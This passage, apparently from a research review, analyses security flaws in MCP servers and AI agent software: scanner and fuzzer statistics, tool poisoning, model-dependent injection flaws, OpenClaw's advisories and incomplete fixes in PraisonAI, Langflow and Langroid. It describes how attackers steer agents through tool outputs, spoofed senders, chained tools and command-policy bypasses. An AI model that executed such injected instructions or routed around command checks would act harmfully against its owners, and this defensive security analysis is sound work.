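| Insecure handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
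| Token passthrough | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | None measured | None |

Command injection drops from fourth place to seventh after the correction. The estimate is still rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.09 to 0.32 per cent, and it depends on one person's judgement of 42 findings.

The correction also leaves out flaws that the scanner missed, because it only removes false alarms. Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and discovered real flaws in two, a miss rate of 1.7 per cent, which the paper calls small. But the scanner covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed flaws in about 4,000 files. By comparison, it reported 4,719 findings in total, many of them false. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the corrected shares could be well below the true ones, especially for token passthrough,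 the class to which both missed flaws belonged.

A high share of flawed servers also doesn't mean a high share of affected users. Half of the servers in the census have no stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users can mark projects they like. Among the most popular tenth, 7.5 per cent had a high-severity finding.

### Is tool poisoning really absent?

The scanner found no tool poisoning. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027 per cent of servers could have poisoning of the kind the scanner can detect. That limit assumes that the scanner examined the tool descriptions of all 14,353 servers, but it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. The same formula applied to 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09 per cent.

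The bigger uncertainty is whether the patterns would recognise a poisoned description. Kraishan acknowledges that disguised instructions would escape them. Other scanners have missed a great deal too. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and tried two scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected 4 of the 120, all with poisoned descriptions.

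According to the security company Wallarm, an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 publicly listed MCP servers in 2025 and found some kind of tool poisoning in roughly 5.5 per cent, which would be about 100 servers. The census found none in a population more than seven times as large. The two studies covered different sets of servers, and Kraishan warns that rates from different studies may reflect how each team tuned its detector as much as the state of the servers. The census is good evidence that blatant poisoning, of the sort seen in published demonstrations, is rare in the official registry, but weak evidence about disguised poisoning or other marketplaces.

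### The 253 flaws of October 2026

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran the tools instead of reading their code. It used a fuzzer, also called ToFu, which is a program that tests software by sending it many awkward inputs. Most fuzzers detect flaws by looking for crashes, so they would miss a file tool that returns the contents of a private file without crashing. ToFu therefore bases its tests on the tool's description. If the description says an argument is a file within the workspace, ToFu tries paths that lead elsewhere and reports a flaw if the tool accepts them. A language model chooses which of 74 prepared checks fit each tool, and ordinary code decides whether the tool has failed one.

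The researchers started with 13,875 records of MCP servers. They kept projects with at least ten stars that were written in Python or JavaScript, and found 1,404 that offered tools. They could properly test only 273 of these, as the others often needed a login or an outside service. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand and removed 103 that weren't vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers.

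| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output (hostile text returned without being made safe) | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection (a caller can forge or corrupt log entries) | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, calls the paper's "verified bugs" security vulnerabilities. The difference matters because 173 of the 253 are reflected output or log injection, whose harm depends on which program later displays the output or reads the log. The total also depends on which checks were included. Ananto and colleagues added the check for reflected output during development, after a test run turned up bugs that no existing check covered. Without the reflected-output bugs, the total would be 138.

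The bugs found also vary from run to run. The researchers ran the main test three times and got 436, 428 and 427 candidates before manual review. Only 342 appeared in all three runs.

### Six analysers, one set of servers

Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers. ToFu flagged 118 servers and Claude Sonnet 5, which they asked to review each tool, flagged 119, but only 71 servers were on both lists. CodeQL, a widely used program for analysing source code, flagged 95. A Cisco scanner flagged the fewest, 46. Together, the six analysers flagged 206 different servers. The share of servers reported to have problems would therefore be 17 per cent using the Cisco scanner alone, 43 per cent using ToFu alone, and 75 per cent using all six.

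The six were not all designed to find the same kinds of problem. ToolFuzz, which flagged 92 servers, tests for tools that fail or give an agent wrong answers, whether or not security is at stake. Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of a flaw. The analyser VIPER-MCP confirmed attacks on four servers where ToFu reported nothing, all through tools whose stated purpose is to run code or commands. Ananto and colleagues argue that such a tool is working as intended, though someone who installed one without realising what it could do might disagree.

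A scan from November 2026 uses a broader definition. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) combined conventional code analysis with a language model to examine 10,121 MCP servers, and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They tested 150 of the reports, from 100 servers, and confirmed 124. They counted a report as confirmed if an analyst could reproduce the predicted effect in a sandbox, which doesn't show whether the tool was meant to have that effect. Zha and colleagues say that the 27,123 reports don't measure how common confirmed vulnerabilities are.

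| Source | What it counts | Largest group | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 24 published CVEs | Command injection | 7 of 24 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 102 published CVEs | Injection of commands or code | Part of the "over 60 per cent" |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Suspicious code in 14,353 servers | Unauthenticated exposure | 0.18% of servers, corrected |
| Ananto and colleagues | 253 bugs reproduced in 118 servers | Reflected output | 3 of 253 |

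Each method finds a different flaw most often, largely because of what it can detect. ToFu starts each server on the researchers' own machine and calls its tools directly, so it wouldn't detect a missing login, which is the census's largest class. It also misses loose rules about which websites may send requests, which a pattern scanner can find in a line of configuration. Reading the code has limits too, because, as Padilla points out, a deployed server may run a different version from the published one or have settings that its operator changed.

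Command injection makes up 29 per cent of He and colleagues' CVEs but is rare in both the census and ToFu's results. It lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, so researchers have good reason to look for and report it. Few would put as much effort into finding a forged log entry. A list of CVEs is therefore a better guide to which serious flaws researchers find than to which flaws a typical server has.

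### Old bugs in new places, or a class of their own?

Some of the published evidence supports the view that these flaws are old kinds of bugs. He et al. studied six of their CVEs in detail and found that none required a new attack technique. They say the server-side flaws can be exploited without involving a language model. Remote MCP argues that command injection in MCP servers is the same mistake developers have made for years. On this view, the main task is to get developers to apply remedies they already know.

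In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue that older kinds of bug have obscured a new kind, in which the attack needs a language model to work. They count only 11 of these among the 1,229 flaws in an earlier dataset on AI software. Many of the rest were ordinary flaws in AI products. For instance, if a program runs hidden code while loading a doctored model file, the attack succeeds before anyone asks the model a question.

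Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LiLCVE to separate the two kinds. They searched three public databases for 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a site that pays rewards for flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 distinct flaws. Five security researchers then read the records and reconstructed how each attack worked. They judged 116 flaws relevant to software built around language models. The model played no part in the attack in 75 of these, and was a necessary step in the other 41. They left a flaw out of the 41 when the evidence was insufficient.

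| How the model takes part | Flaws |
|---|---|
| It writes code or an expression that the software runs | 20 |
| It writes a database query that the software runs | 7 |
| It chooses a tool or supplies the arguments for a privileged action | 7 |
| Its output is displayed unsafely, for example as part of a web page | 4 |
| Its output is parsed or passed on unsafely by other code | 3 |

One of the seven query flaws was in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data. The model wrote database queries, and the library ran them without restricting what they could do. An attacker could supply text that led the model to write a query that created files on the machine. The developers fixed this by making the database itself block dangerous actions while still allowing ordinary reads.

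Ma and colleagues also argue that the 41 flaws are unusually severe, but their comparison differs between the abstract and the body. In the abstract, the share of Critical flaws is 15.5 per cent higher than among the other flaws in AI software and 30.3 per cent higher than among conventional ones. In the body, the figures are 28.8 and 35.1 per cent. The only underlying share given in the text is 51.2 per cent Critical, which matches 21 of 41. With so few flaws, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is about 37 to 66 per cent.

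Even if the 41 are more severe, the model may not be the reason. Four weakness types involving injection or code execution account for 27 of them, and flaws that let an attacker run code tend to get high severity scores whether or not a model is involved. A fairer test would compare injection flaws that need a model with injection flaws that don't.

Combinations of tools are another argument for a new class. Of the reports from Zha and colleagues, 8,422 (31 per cent) involved a chain of tools on the same server. In their example, one tool runs commands after checking them for forbidden words, and another writes files. The first tool doesn't check the contents of files that a command uses, so a file written by the second can contain what the check would have refused. A reviewer who looks at each tool separately may find both acceptable.

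The researchers tested 20 of the chain reports and confirmed 19. When they ran the last tool in each confirmed chain without the earlier steps, the attack failed all 19 times. Nothing in the code connects the tools, because the model or the user decides at run time which to call and in what order. Wu and Nan (2026) similarly warn in *ChainFuzzer* that tests of single tools can miss flaws in which one tool stores data and another later uses it.

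### How the definition decides the answer

The argument injection in Anthropic's Git server fits both classifications, since one describes the weakness in the code and the other describes how an attacker reaches it. He and colleagues classify it by the missing check, which makes it an old kind of bug. An outsider had to attack it through the model, so Ma and colleagues' definition would also put it among the flaws in which the model supplies the arguments for a privileged action.

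The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 41 flaws are 35 per cent of the 116 that Ma and colleagues considered relevant, but 1.4 per cent of the 2,888 they started with. A reader could cite the same paper to argue either that model-dependent flaws are common or that they are negligible.

For a developer fixing a single tool, the old-bugs view is mostly right. The repairs to LlamaIndex and the Git server both add an ordinary check at the point where the software acts, and neither is meant to make the model more reliable. But outsiders can influence a tool's input through the model, so the developer can't rely on a trusted user to keep that input safe. Ma and colleagues also found that AI coding agents repaired a smaller share of the model-dependent flaws than of the others.

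Chains of tools are the strongest case for a new kind of flaw, though not an entirely new one. The problem with Hardy's compiler also came from a combination of two functions, but Tymshare's engineers could have found both in its code. An agent's tools depend on what each user has installed, so a developer can't list every combination in advance.

### Who looks, and what gets a CVE

A rise in published flaws may only mean that people started looking for them. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and Girnus and colleagues attribute the jump to Google's systematic audits of TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. They also suspect that Western databases underrepresent Chinese AI products. Tencent's software accounted for 8 of the 35 AI flaws submitted to Trend Micro's reward programme.

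Academic researchers have concentrated on the model. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. About 66 per cent dealt mainly with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection, while only four papers (4.7 per cent) dealt with the actions an agent takes through its tools. The CVE lists consist mostly of flaws in code, so they give a very different impression from the papers of what usually goes wrong.

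The CVE system favours old kinds of bug. Each record names a product and its affected versions, which works well for a missing path check but much less well for a model that follows a stranger's instructions, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Vendors sometimes reject reports of such behaviour, and they may also fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number, as happened with the plugin pins. A flaw that Zha and colleagues reported in a popular browser-automation server was first ruled out of scope but later patched. The fact that most CVEs describe conventional bugs is therefore weaker evidence for the old-bugs view than it first appears.

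Severity scores and dates also need careful reading. According to Escape's *LLM security testing*, Microsoft rated EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A count will therefore list the flaw as Critical or High depending on which score it uses. In He and colleagues' data, 14 of the 24 flaws appear to date from January 2025, but only because many sources gave just the year and the researchers' software filled in the first of January, so the dataset can't support claims about monthly trends.

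Attention can also concentrate on a single program. OpenClaw received 470 security advisories in eleven weeks, nearly twenty times the number of flaws in He and colleagues' dataset.

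## Why did one agent program collect 470 security advisories in eleven weeks?

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025 and called it Clawdbot. It became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then took its present name on 29 January, two days before the first of the 470 advisories.

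In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted the advisories up to 15 April by the part of the program at fault, and compared the code before and after some of the fixes. They think the same mistakes recurred largely because OpenClaw makes trust decisions separately in many places.

### From a chat message to a command

When the owner sends OpenClaw a request on Telegram, the message first reaches an adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The advisories cover fifteen platforms, each with its own adapter. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against the owner's list of permitted people, then passes the message to the gateway, a central server that authenticates the other parts of the program and carries messages between them. The agent runtime then assembles the model's context from the message, the earlier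 conversation and any skills the owner has installed, and calls the model.

The runtime can carry out some of the model's tool calls itself, such as reading a file. A command for the owner's computer goes back through the gateway to a local program that runs there with broad privileges. This program applies the command policy by checking the command against a list of allowed ones and looking up any approval the owner has given, and then runs it. Sandboxed commands run inside a container, and the others run directly on the computer.

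Every one of these parts has a boundary to guard, and Suwansathit and colleagues found advisories for all of them.

| Part | What it should check | February snapshot | 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Who is connecting and what they may do | 40 | 121 |
| Message channels | Who sent a message | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | What a tool call may do | 40 | 69 |
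| Container | What a sandboxed command can reach | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | What the agent installs and loads | 7 | 28 |
| Model's context | Where a piece of text came from | 5 | 11 |
| Other | Various | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated Critical and 47 High, which makes sense because every other part relies on it.

The advisories came in three waves: 73 up to 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 between the start of March and 15 April. The pace peaked at about 12 a day in late February, then fell to about 5. The first wave seems to have had many sources, although Suwansathit and colleagues describe it as a coordinated audit. AISLE, a company whose AI system looks for vulnerabilities, reported in mid-February that it had found 15 of the 73 and that nobody else had found more.

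Some of the paper's figures are out of date. Its totals run to April, but its detailed analysis still uses February counts, such as 35 advisories for message channels where the full collection has 119. It also gives 57 for tool dispatch, which is the February figure for tool dispatch and the container combined. The first two waves add up to 223 advisories, but the February snapshot has 190, perhaps because it was taken before the month was over.

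### Accepting a name in place of an identity

Messaging platforms generally give each account a permanent identifier and let the user choose a name that others see. An adapter should use the identifier to decide whether a sender is on the owner's list. In 13 of the 35 advisories on message channels in the February snapshot, the adapter also accepted a name that the sender could change. The affected adapters include those for Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage.

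For example, an owner might let a colleague called Nadia use the agent through Nextcloud Talk, the chat service of a popular file-sharing program, by adding her permanent identifier, "nadia", to the list. Before the fix, the adapter accepted any sender whose identifier or display name was on the list. It now checks only the identifier.

| Sender | Permanent identifier | Display name | Before the fix | After the fix |
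|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | nadia | Nadia O. | Accepted | Accepted |
| Somebody else | tk417 | nadia | Accepted | Refused |
| Somebody else | tk417 | Tomas | Refused | Refused |

The middle row shows the flaw. Any user of the service could choose that display name, and OpenClaw would then treat their messages as instructions from a permitted person. An attacker didn't need prompt injection, because the agent was doing what it should do for someone on the list.

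The developers fixed this by no longer passing the display name to the function that checks the list. They also removed "matched by name" from the function's possible results, so the compiler now reports an error in any code that still expects that result.

Telegram's usernames are riskier in one respect, because a user can give one up and somebody else can claim it. A stranger could end up on an owner's list of allowed senders without the owner changing anything. OpenClaw's developers regarded accepting usernames as a feature, and an automated test confirmed that a group message from a listed username got through. Since the fix, the test has required OpenClaw to block that message unless the list contains the sender's numeric identifier.

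That old test is probably the most useful detail in the paper because it shows that the developers chose to match names, so that owners could type a name instead of looking up a number. More tests written with the same intention would also have passed.

Usernames already in owners' lists would have stopped working, so the developers added a repair tool that looks up each username's numeric identifier on Telegram and rewrites the list. This preserves the owner's existing permissions, but if a stranger had already taken over a username, the tool would record the stranger's identifier.

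Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen flaws. That would have worked if the function's author had understood the danger of matching senders by name. But the developers wanted name matching, so they might well have built it into the shared function and exposed every adapter at once. There would then have been one advisory and one fix, so the use of separate checks explains the number of advisories better than it explains the mistake itself.

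### Later failures of the sender check

Later advisories had different causes. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), from 2 March, describes two kinds of chat command that OpenClaw carried out without checking the sender. One stopped the agent's work and the other listed the available models, so the harm was limited.

A WhatsApp flaw let a group's identifier match a list meant for individual senders with extra privileges, according to the record published by NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages. Using permanent identifiers doesn't prevent this mistake, because a group can have one too. The flaw appeared in version 2026.3.22, after the first two waves of advisories, and version 2026.6.6 fixed it.

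In July, GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) described a fault in how OpenClaw handled Telegram's interactive callbacks, such as button presses in a chat. OpenClaw could mark the user who triggered the callback as authorised before checking the list of people allowed to give commands. Two records from 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) on the Slack adapter and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100582* (2026) on the Microsoft Teams adapter, have "missing authorization" in their titles.

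None of these descriptions mentions a display name, so that error may be gone. But the rule that only permitted people can instruct the agent kept failing in code that handled other kinds of messages or identifiers.

### Why can't the command policy just read the command?

OpenClaw's policy checked the text of each command, on the assumption that the text shows what the computer will do. Between 22 and 24 February, the developers fixed three flaws where this assumption failed in different ways.

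One of them came from the shell, which can join fragments of text or replace part of a line with the output of another command. The policy handled one of the shell's rules differently than the shell did, so it could miss a command inside another one. OpenClaw now rejects any text that contains the construction involved.

Another flaw involved program files that contain many tools and use the first argument to choose which one runs. OpenClaw stored an owner's approval under the file's name, so approving one tool could also approve the others, including one that runs any command. The developers wrote a new module that identifies the tool inside the file and stores no lasting approval if it can't.

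The last flaw let banned options through when their names were shortened. OpenClaw let some simple utilities run without approval but banned their dangerous options. The policy checked only for each option's full name, but many programs also accept a shortened form. It now expands abbreviations before comparing them and rejects any option it doesn't recognise.

Unlike a file path, a command has no standard form that a program can check. Its effect depends on the shell, the installed programs, their settings and the files they read, most of which can't be determined from the command's text. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell. That would prevent the shell from rewriting commands, but the policy would still have to account for programs that contain many tools and for shortened options.

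Later advisories support this. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists a June flaw in which the shell's own options, written in combined form, got past a second check of the command. Version 2026.5.12 fixed it. Kodem's *openclaw vulnerabilities* includes an advisory about the list of allowed commands, which also missed alternative names for an option in PowerShell, the Windows shell.

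People who approve commands also have to rely on the text. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), OpenClaw's approval screen could shorten a very long command while the program kept the full version to run. The owner might approve a command that looked harmless without seeing the rest of it.

### How moderate flaws add up to a severe one

An advisory normally rates each flaw separately. Suwansathit and colleagues used the patches to work out how flaws in three parts of OpenClaw could combine. The code for outgoing messages and the code for the agent's tools both let a caller choose the gateway's address. OpenClaw sends its access token when it connects, so connecting to the wrong address could give the token to a stranger. The gateway let anyone with that token change the list of approved commands through the same route that carried ordinary commands.

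Choosing a gateway address is harmless if only the owner can do it, and changing the approvals is harmless if only the owner has the token. Together, the flaws let an outsider who could influence one of the agent's tool calls run commands on the owner's computer. The paper rates the individual flaws as Moderate or High. It refers to three advisories, but its reference list contains two, which cover three code changes.

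The developers fixed every step of the chain. Outgoing messages now always use the configured gateway, and the agent's tools accept only local addresses and the one the owner set. The gateway no longer allows approvals to be changed by that route. This last fix alone would have stopped the chain as described, but a stolen token would still have been serious.

ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports that in April researchers at the security company Cyera disclosed another such chain, made up of four flaws, and that the maintainers have patched them all. One flaw was a gap in the sandbox between checking a file's destination and writing the file.

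A reviewer who examined only one of these components could reasonably have approved it. The danger came from the assumptions built into each component about the others, and no single check covered the whole route from tool call to command.

### Do scattered checks explain the recurrence?

In the paper's terms, OpenClaw enforces trust "per-call-site". A call site is a place in the code that calls a particular function. If every call site has to make its own check, a developer who adds a new route to a sensitive operation must also remember to add the check and write it correctly.

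The most convincing evidence comes from cases where OpenClaw already had a suitable check but one route bypassed it. For example, a GCVE (2026) record shows that, until version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw's gateway failed to discard permissions that some kinds of client had claimed for themselves.

OpenClaw also stored messages from one agent session to another in the same form as messages from the user, so the receiving model couldn't tell them apart. The fix, published in February, records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. On 9 April, two advisories described less trusted text that had still reached the model as a trusted system message. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) concerns requests that wake the agent, and GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) concerns output from background tasks, where one route missed a step meant to lower the text's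 level of trust.

A professional audit by the security company Trail of Bits later found some of the same problems. It confirmed 24 flaws, 2 of them High and none Critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's own report. OpenClaw has fixed the flaws that needed action. The recurring causes included permissions that got lost between the steps of a request, which fits the paper's thesis well, and several internal names for the same thing. The auditors also found checks that didn't match what the program later did, which can happen even if a program has only one check.

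Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested more directly whether later flaws resembled earlier ones. They studied 229 OpenClaw advisories from before April and wrote rules that two code-analysis programs could use to find similar code. They then ran the rules on the vulnerable code behind 217 later advisories. With the new rules, the programs flagged 66.8 and 75.1 per cent of the later cases, against 21.7 and 13.8 per cent with their standard rules. The new rules' rates were within four percentage points of their rates for the earlier advisories, which suggests that the later flaws were much like the earlier ones.

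The test used a loose standard, though, counting a case as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed. When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code, they got more than 7,000 warnings. Of the 50 they checked, only 6 matched the pattern that the rule was written to detect. Rules that raise so many false alarms will flag some of the right files by chance, so the high percentages probably overstate the resemblance. A resemblance between flaws also doesn't show that scattered checks caused them.

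The thesis also fits some parts of OpenClaw better than others. The February flaws in the command policy came from a mistaken idea of what a command's text can show, and centralizing the policy would not have corrected that mistake. The problem with the container settings was simpler, because OpenClaw passed them to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without validating them. The fix included a new 208-line module that rejects dangerous settings.

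The 446 advisories with usable code in Zhang and colleagues' collection also cover a wide range of weaknesses, with 84 CWE types in all. Five types that involve missing or faulty access checks account for 136 of the advisories, or about 30 per cent, and the rest need some other explanation.

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude with a broader explanation, that each part of OpenClaw assumed its inputs came from cooperative and trusted sources. That assumption seems to me a deeper cause than the placement of the checks.

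OpenClaw's maintainers say they designed the program for one trusted person per agent, which supports this explanation. Such a program has little need for a central check on who is making a request. OpenClaw came to need one when people connected it to group chats and companies began using it, but by then every adapter had its own code.

### Attention, growth and the missing comparison

The total is high in large part because so many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, and its maintainers describe a CVE against it as a "career trophy". They had received 1,309 reports by 30 April, about 12 a day since 10 January. They published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. The maintainers have an interest in calling reports invalid, but even the published ones would have been more than most volunteer projects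 could handle.

The way the project publishes advisories also raises the count. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, explains that maintainers can publish an advisory on GitHub on their own, while a CVE requires a numbering authority. When the security company VulnCheck asked to assess 170 OpenClaw advisories that had no CVE, one maintainer replied that GitHub's advisories were enough for now. Under the project's triage rules, in skills.sh's *Security Triage*, maintainers also should not close a report just because they have fixed the development version, if the latest release still has the flaw. A less open project could have fixed many of the same flaws and published far fewer advisories.

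Gooding adds that people can mistake a count of advisories for a count of unpatched flaws. The number of advisories doesn't measure attacks either. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* lists 401 CVEs for OpenClaw. Of these, 11 have a publicly known exploit, and none appears in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

Rapid growth is a separate and probably important explanation. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports more than 80,000 commits by 26 August, an average of over 250 a day since the project began. Some contributors used automated systems to submit hundreds of proposed changes at once. Reviewers facing that volume will miss mistakes however well the developers have organised the code, and the WhatsApp flaw shows that new versions introduced new ones. Security fixes also caused problems for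 users, and the maintainers recall complaints when they tightened the limits on which files the agent could reach.

To separate these causes, researchers would need a similar agent that had grown as fast and attracted as much scrutiny, but enforced each rule with one shared check. Both Suwansathit and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied only OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect many of their rules to work on other agents, but they haven't tested that. Flaws also recur in other software. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages for Node.js, tracks cases in which a package gets a new advisory for a type of flaw that an earlier patch was supposed to fix.

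The thirteen sender checks are still good evidence for a narrower claim, because they can be compared within one program. The adapters belonged to the same project and were examined by the same researchers, and their developers repeated one mistake where they had no common code to rely on. We don't know how many of the 470 advisories have a similar history, because the paper breaks down the causes for message channels only in the February snapshot, and 84 of the 119 advisories on those channels came later.

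## Why do flaws come back after a fix?

The thirteen sender flaws in OpenClaw were separate mistakes in separate adapters, so a fix for Telegram could hardly help Discord users. Other flaws return in code that the developers have already patched, and a few months after the fix, a new advisory describes what looks like the same problem.

To tell how two such flaws are related, a reader has to compare the path each attack takes through the code and the security rule it breaks.

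| Relation | Path of the later attack | Security rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened path | The same | The same | Langflow's automatic login |
| Missed sibling path | A different one | The same | PraisonAI's tool loaders |
| Reclassified behaviour | One that the developers had accepted | A stricter one | Langroid's expression evaluator |

How a new flaw relates to the earlier fix affects what the developers should do next. If a path has reopened, they need a stronger check in the same place. If they missed a sibling path, they should look for other routes to the same operation. If behaviour they once intended has been reclassified as a flaw, they have to decide what the software should now allow.

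### The loader that a fix missed

PraisonAI is an open-source system for running teams of agents. When an agent needs a tool, PraisonAI can load the tool's code from a local file. For security, it must not run this code unless the operator has opted in. Without that rule, an attacker who can influence the file, or which tool the agent loads, may be able to run their own code.

PraisonAI's developers fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-40287, by making two parts of the program check for the opt-in. OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (May 2026) explains that they missed a third part, which loads tools when a template overrides the usual ones. The new flaw had a severity of 8.4, and version 4.6.32 added the missing check.

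Developers commonly test a fix by repeating the attack from the original report. In *Beyond the Patch*, independent researcher Garware (2026) examined what that test would have shown here by planting a harmless file, leaving the opt-in switched off, and calling both loaders in three versions of PraisonAI.

| Version | Loader in the original report | Sibling loader |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Ran the file | Ran the file |
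| 4.6.31 | Didn't run it | Ran the file |
| 4.6.32 | Didn't run it | Didn't run it |

A developer who repeated the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the flaw was gone, but an attacker could still break the rule through the other loader.

A blocked attack is weak evidence of a fix by itself, because a loader that doesn't work at all will block it too. If the test installation lacks a component, or the test calls a function that has moved, nothing loads and the version looks fixed. Garware therefore also ran each loader with the opt-in switched on, which authorised it to run the planted file. If the file still didn't run, Garware recorded the result as inconclusive. A successful run showed that the loader worked and that the test was reaching the right code.

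In Garware's test, the planted file wrote a new random token in each run, so a marker left over from an earlier run couldn't count as a violation. Garware tried the test in fourteen prepared situations, two normal and twelve with a deliberate fault, and got the expected verdict each time. The method errs on the side of caution, and an unrelated breakdown can hide a real violation by making the result inconclusive.

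PraisonAI is the only case in which Garware showed the two tests giving different results for the same version. Garware chose it already knowing about the second flaw, so this case can't show how often fixes miss a sibling path. Garware ran all the tests, with AI assistance, and nobody else has reproduced them. The tests called the loaders directly, so they skipped the network request that begins the attack in the advisory.

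A clean result also covers only the paths somebody thought to test. Both loaders passed at 4.6.32, but according to the security company Rapid7, that version's fix had also missed some loading code, which the developers fixed in 4.6.40. Rapid7's record calls the 4.6.32 change a "chokepoint refactor". A chokepoint is a single check that every route to an operation must pass through, but some routes evidently still bypassed this one.

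### The login that stayed open

Langflow automatically logged in every visitor as an administrator, which was convenient for a developer trying out the program on a laptop. A comment in the code said the automatic login setting was only for development, but it was on by default, even on servers that strangers could reach.

IBM handles vulnerability reports for Langflow. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 2 July described the automatic login as a missing authentication check, CVE-2026-9103, with a severity of 9.8. Any caller could obtain an administrator's token that lasted 365 days. Loose cross-origin rules also meant that a website the user visited might be able to steal a token. IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

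On the same day, IBM (2026) published CVE-2026-9198, a flaw that let an attacker combine the automatic login with another weakness to run code on the server. IBM listed the same fixed version for this flaw. In August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

IBM then published a bulletin on 28 October about four more flaws, which affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one of them as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". The article doesn't say which flaw this is, but Trent identifies it as CVE-2026-93680, the authentication bypass, and none of the other three fits the description as well.

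Trent also explains that the earlier fixes made the tokens expire sooner, but the server still issued one to any caller who asked. Earlier expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it's little help when the thief can request another. The server should have required all callers to prove who they were before giving them an administrator's session.

Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default on 22 October, sixteen weeks after the July bulletin. Until then, a user who had followed IBM's July advice and kept the default settings was still exposed. It's less clear whether servers with automatic login switched off were also vulnerable, because IBM's October bulletin doesn't cover this.

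The full fix may have been delayed partly because it was inconvenient. Users who relied on automatic login had to set up a password before upgrading or risk being locked out. Langflow's documentation warns that reinstalling the program to regain access can permanently delete a user's workflows. Shortening the token's lifetime would have caused much less trouble.

As with the automatic login, Langflow's developers had to repeat a repair to the login check for projects that Langflow offers through MCP. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 21 August, the code listed the settings under which callers needed a key but omitted the default setting. When an optional component was on, Langflow treated callers without a key as an administrator. IBM called this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation".

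The August bulletin also describes two flaws in which one code path lacked a check that a similar path had. Langflow had replaced an old set of functions for building workflows but left the old ones reachable. The new function checked that a workflow belonged to the caller, but the old ones didn't, so any logged-in user could run another user's private workflow. Langflow also had a guard against server-side request forgery, but the code that connected to model providers never called it. Version 1.11.2 fixed all of these.

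### When accepted behaviour becomes a flaw

Langroid, a framework for building agents, has a tool that answers questions about tables of data. The model writes an expression, a short piece of code such as a formula for an average, and the tool evaluates it. If the expression can reach Python's general-purpose functions, it can do more than arithmetic, including running commands on the computer.

Langroid's developers tightened the evaluator's default mode in response to CVE-2025-46724 and again for CVE-2026-25481, but its documented trusted mode still allowed access to those functions. The next advisory, CVE-2026-54769, classified that access as a vulnerability, and version 0.65.2 blocked it. Garware's test reached the functions in 0.65.1 but not in 0.65.2.

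Garware found the same access in trusted mode in two much older versions, but doesn't count the earlier patches as incomplete fixes. This is fair, because the patches were for the default mode and the developers didn't regard the behaviour of trusted mode as a flaw at the time. However, the title of the 2026 advisory includes the words "Incomplete eval() Mitigation", so a researcher who counted incomplete fixes by searching titles would probably count this one.

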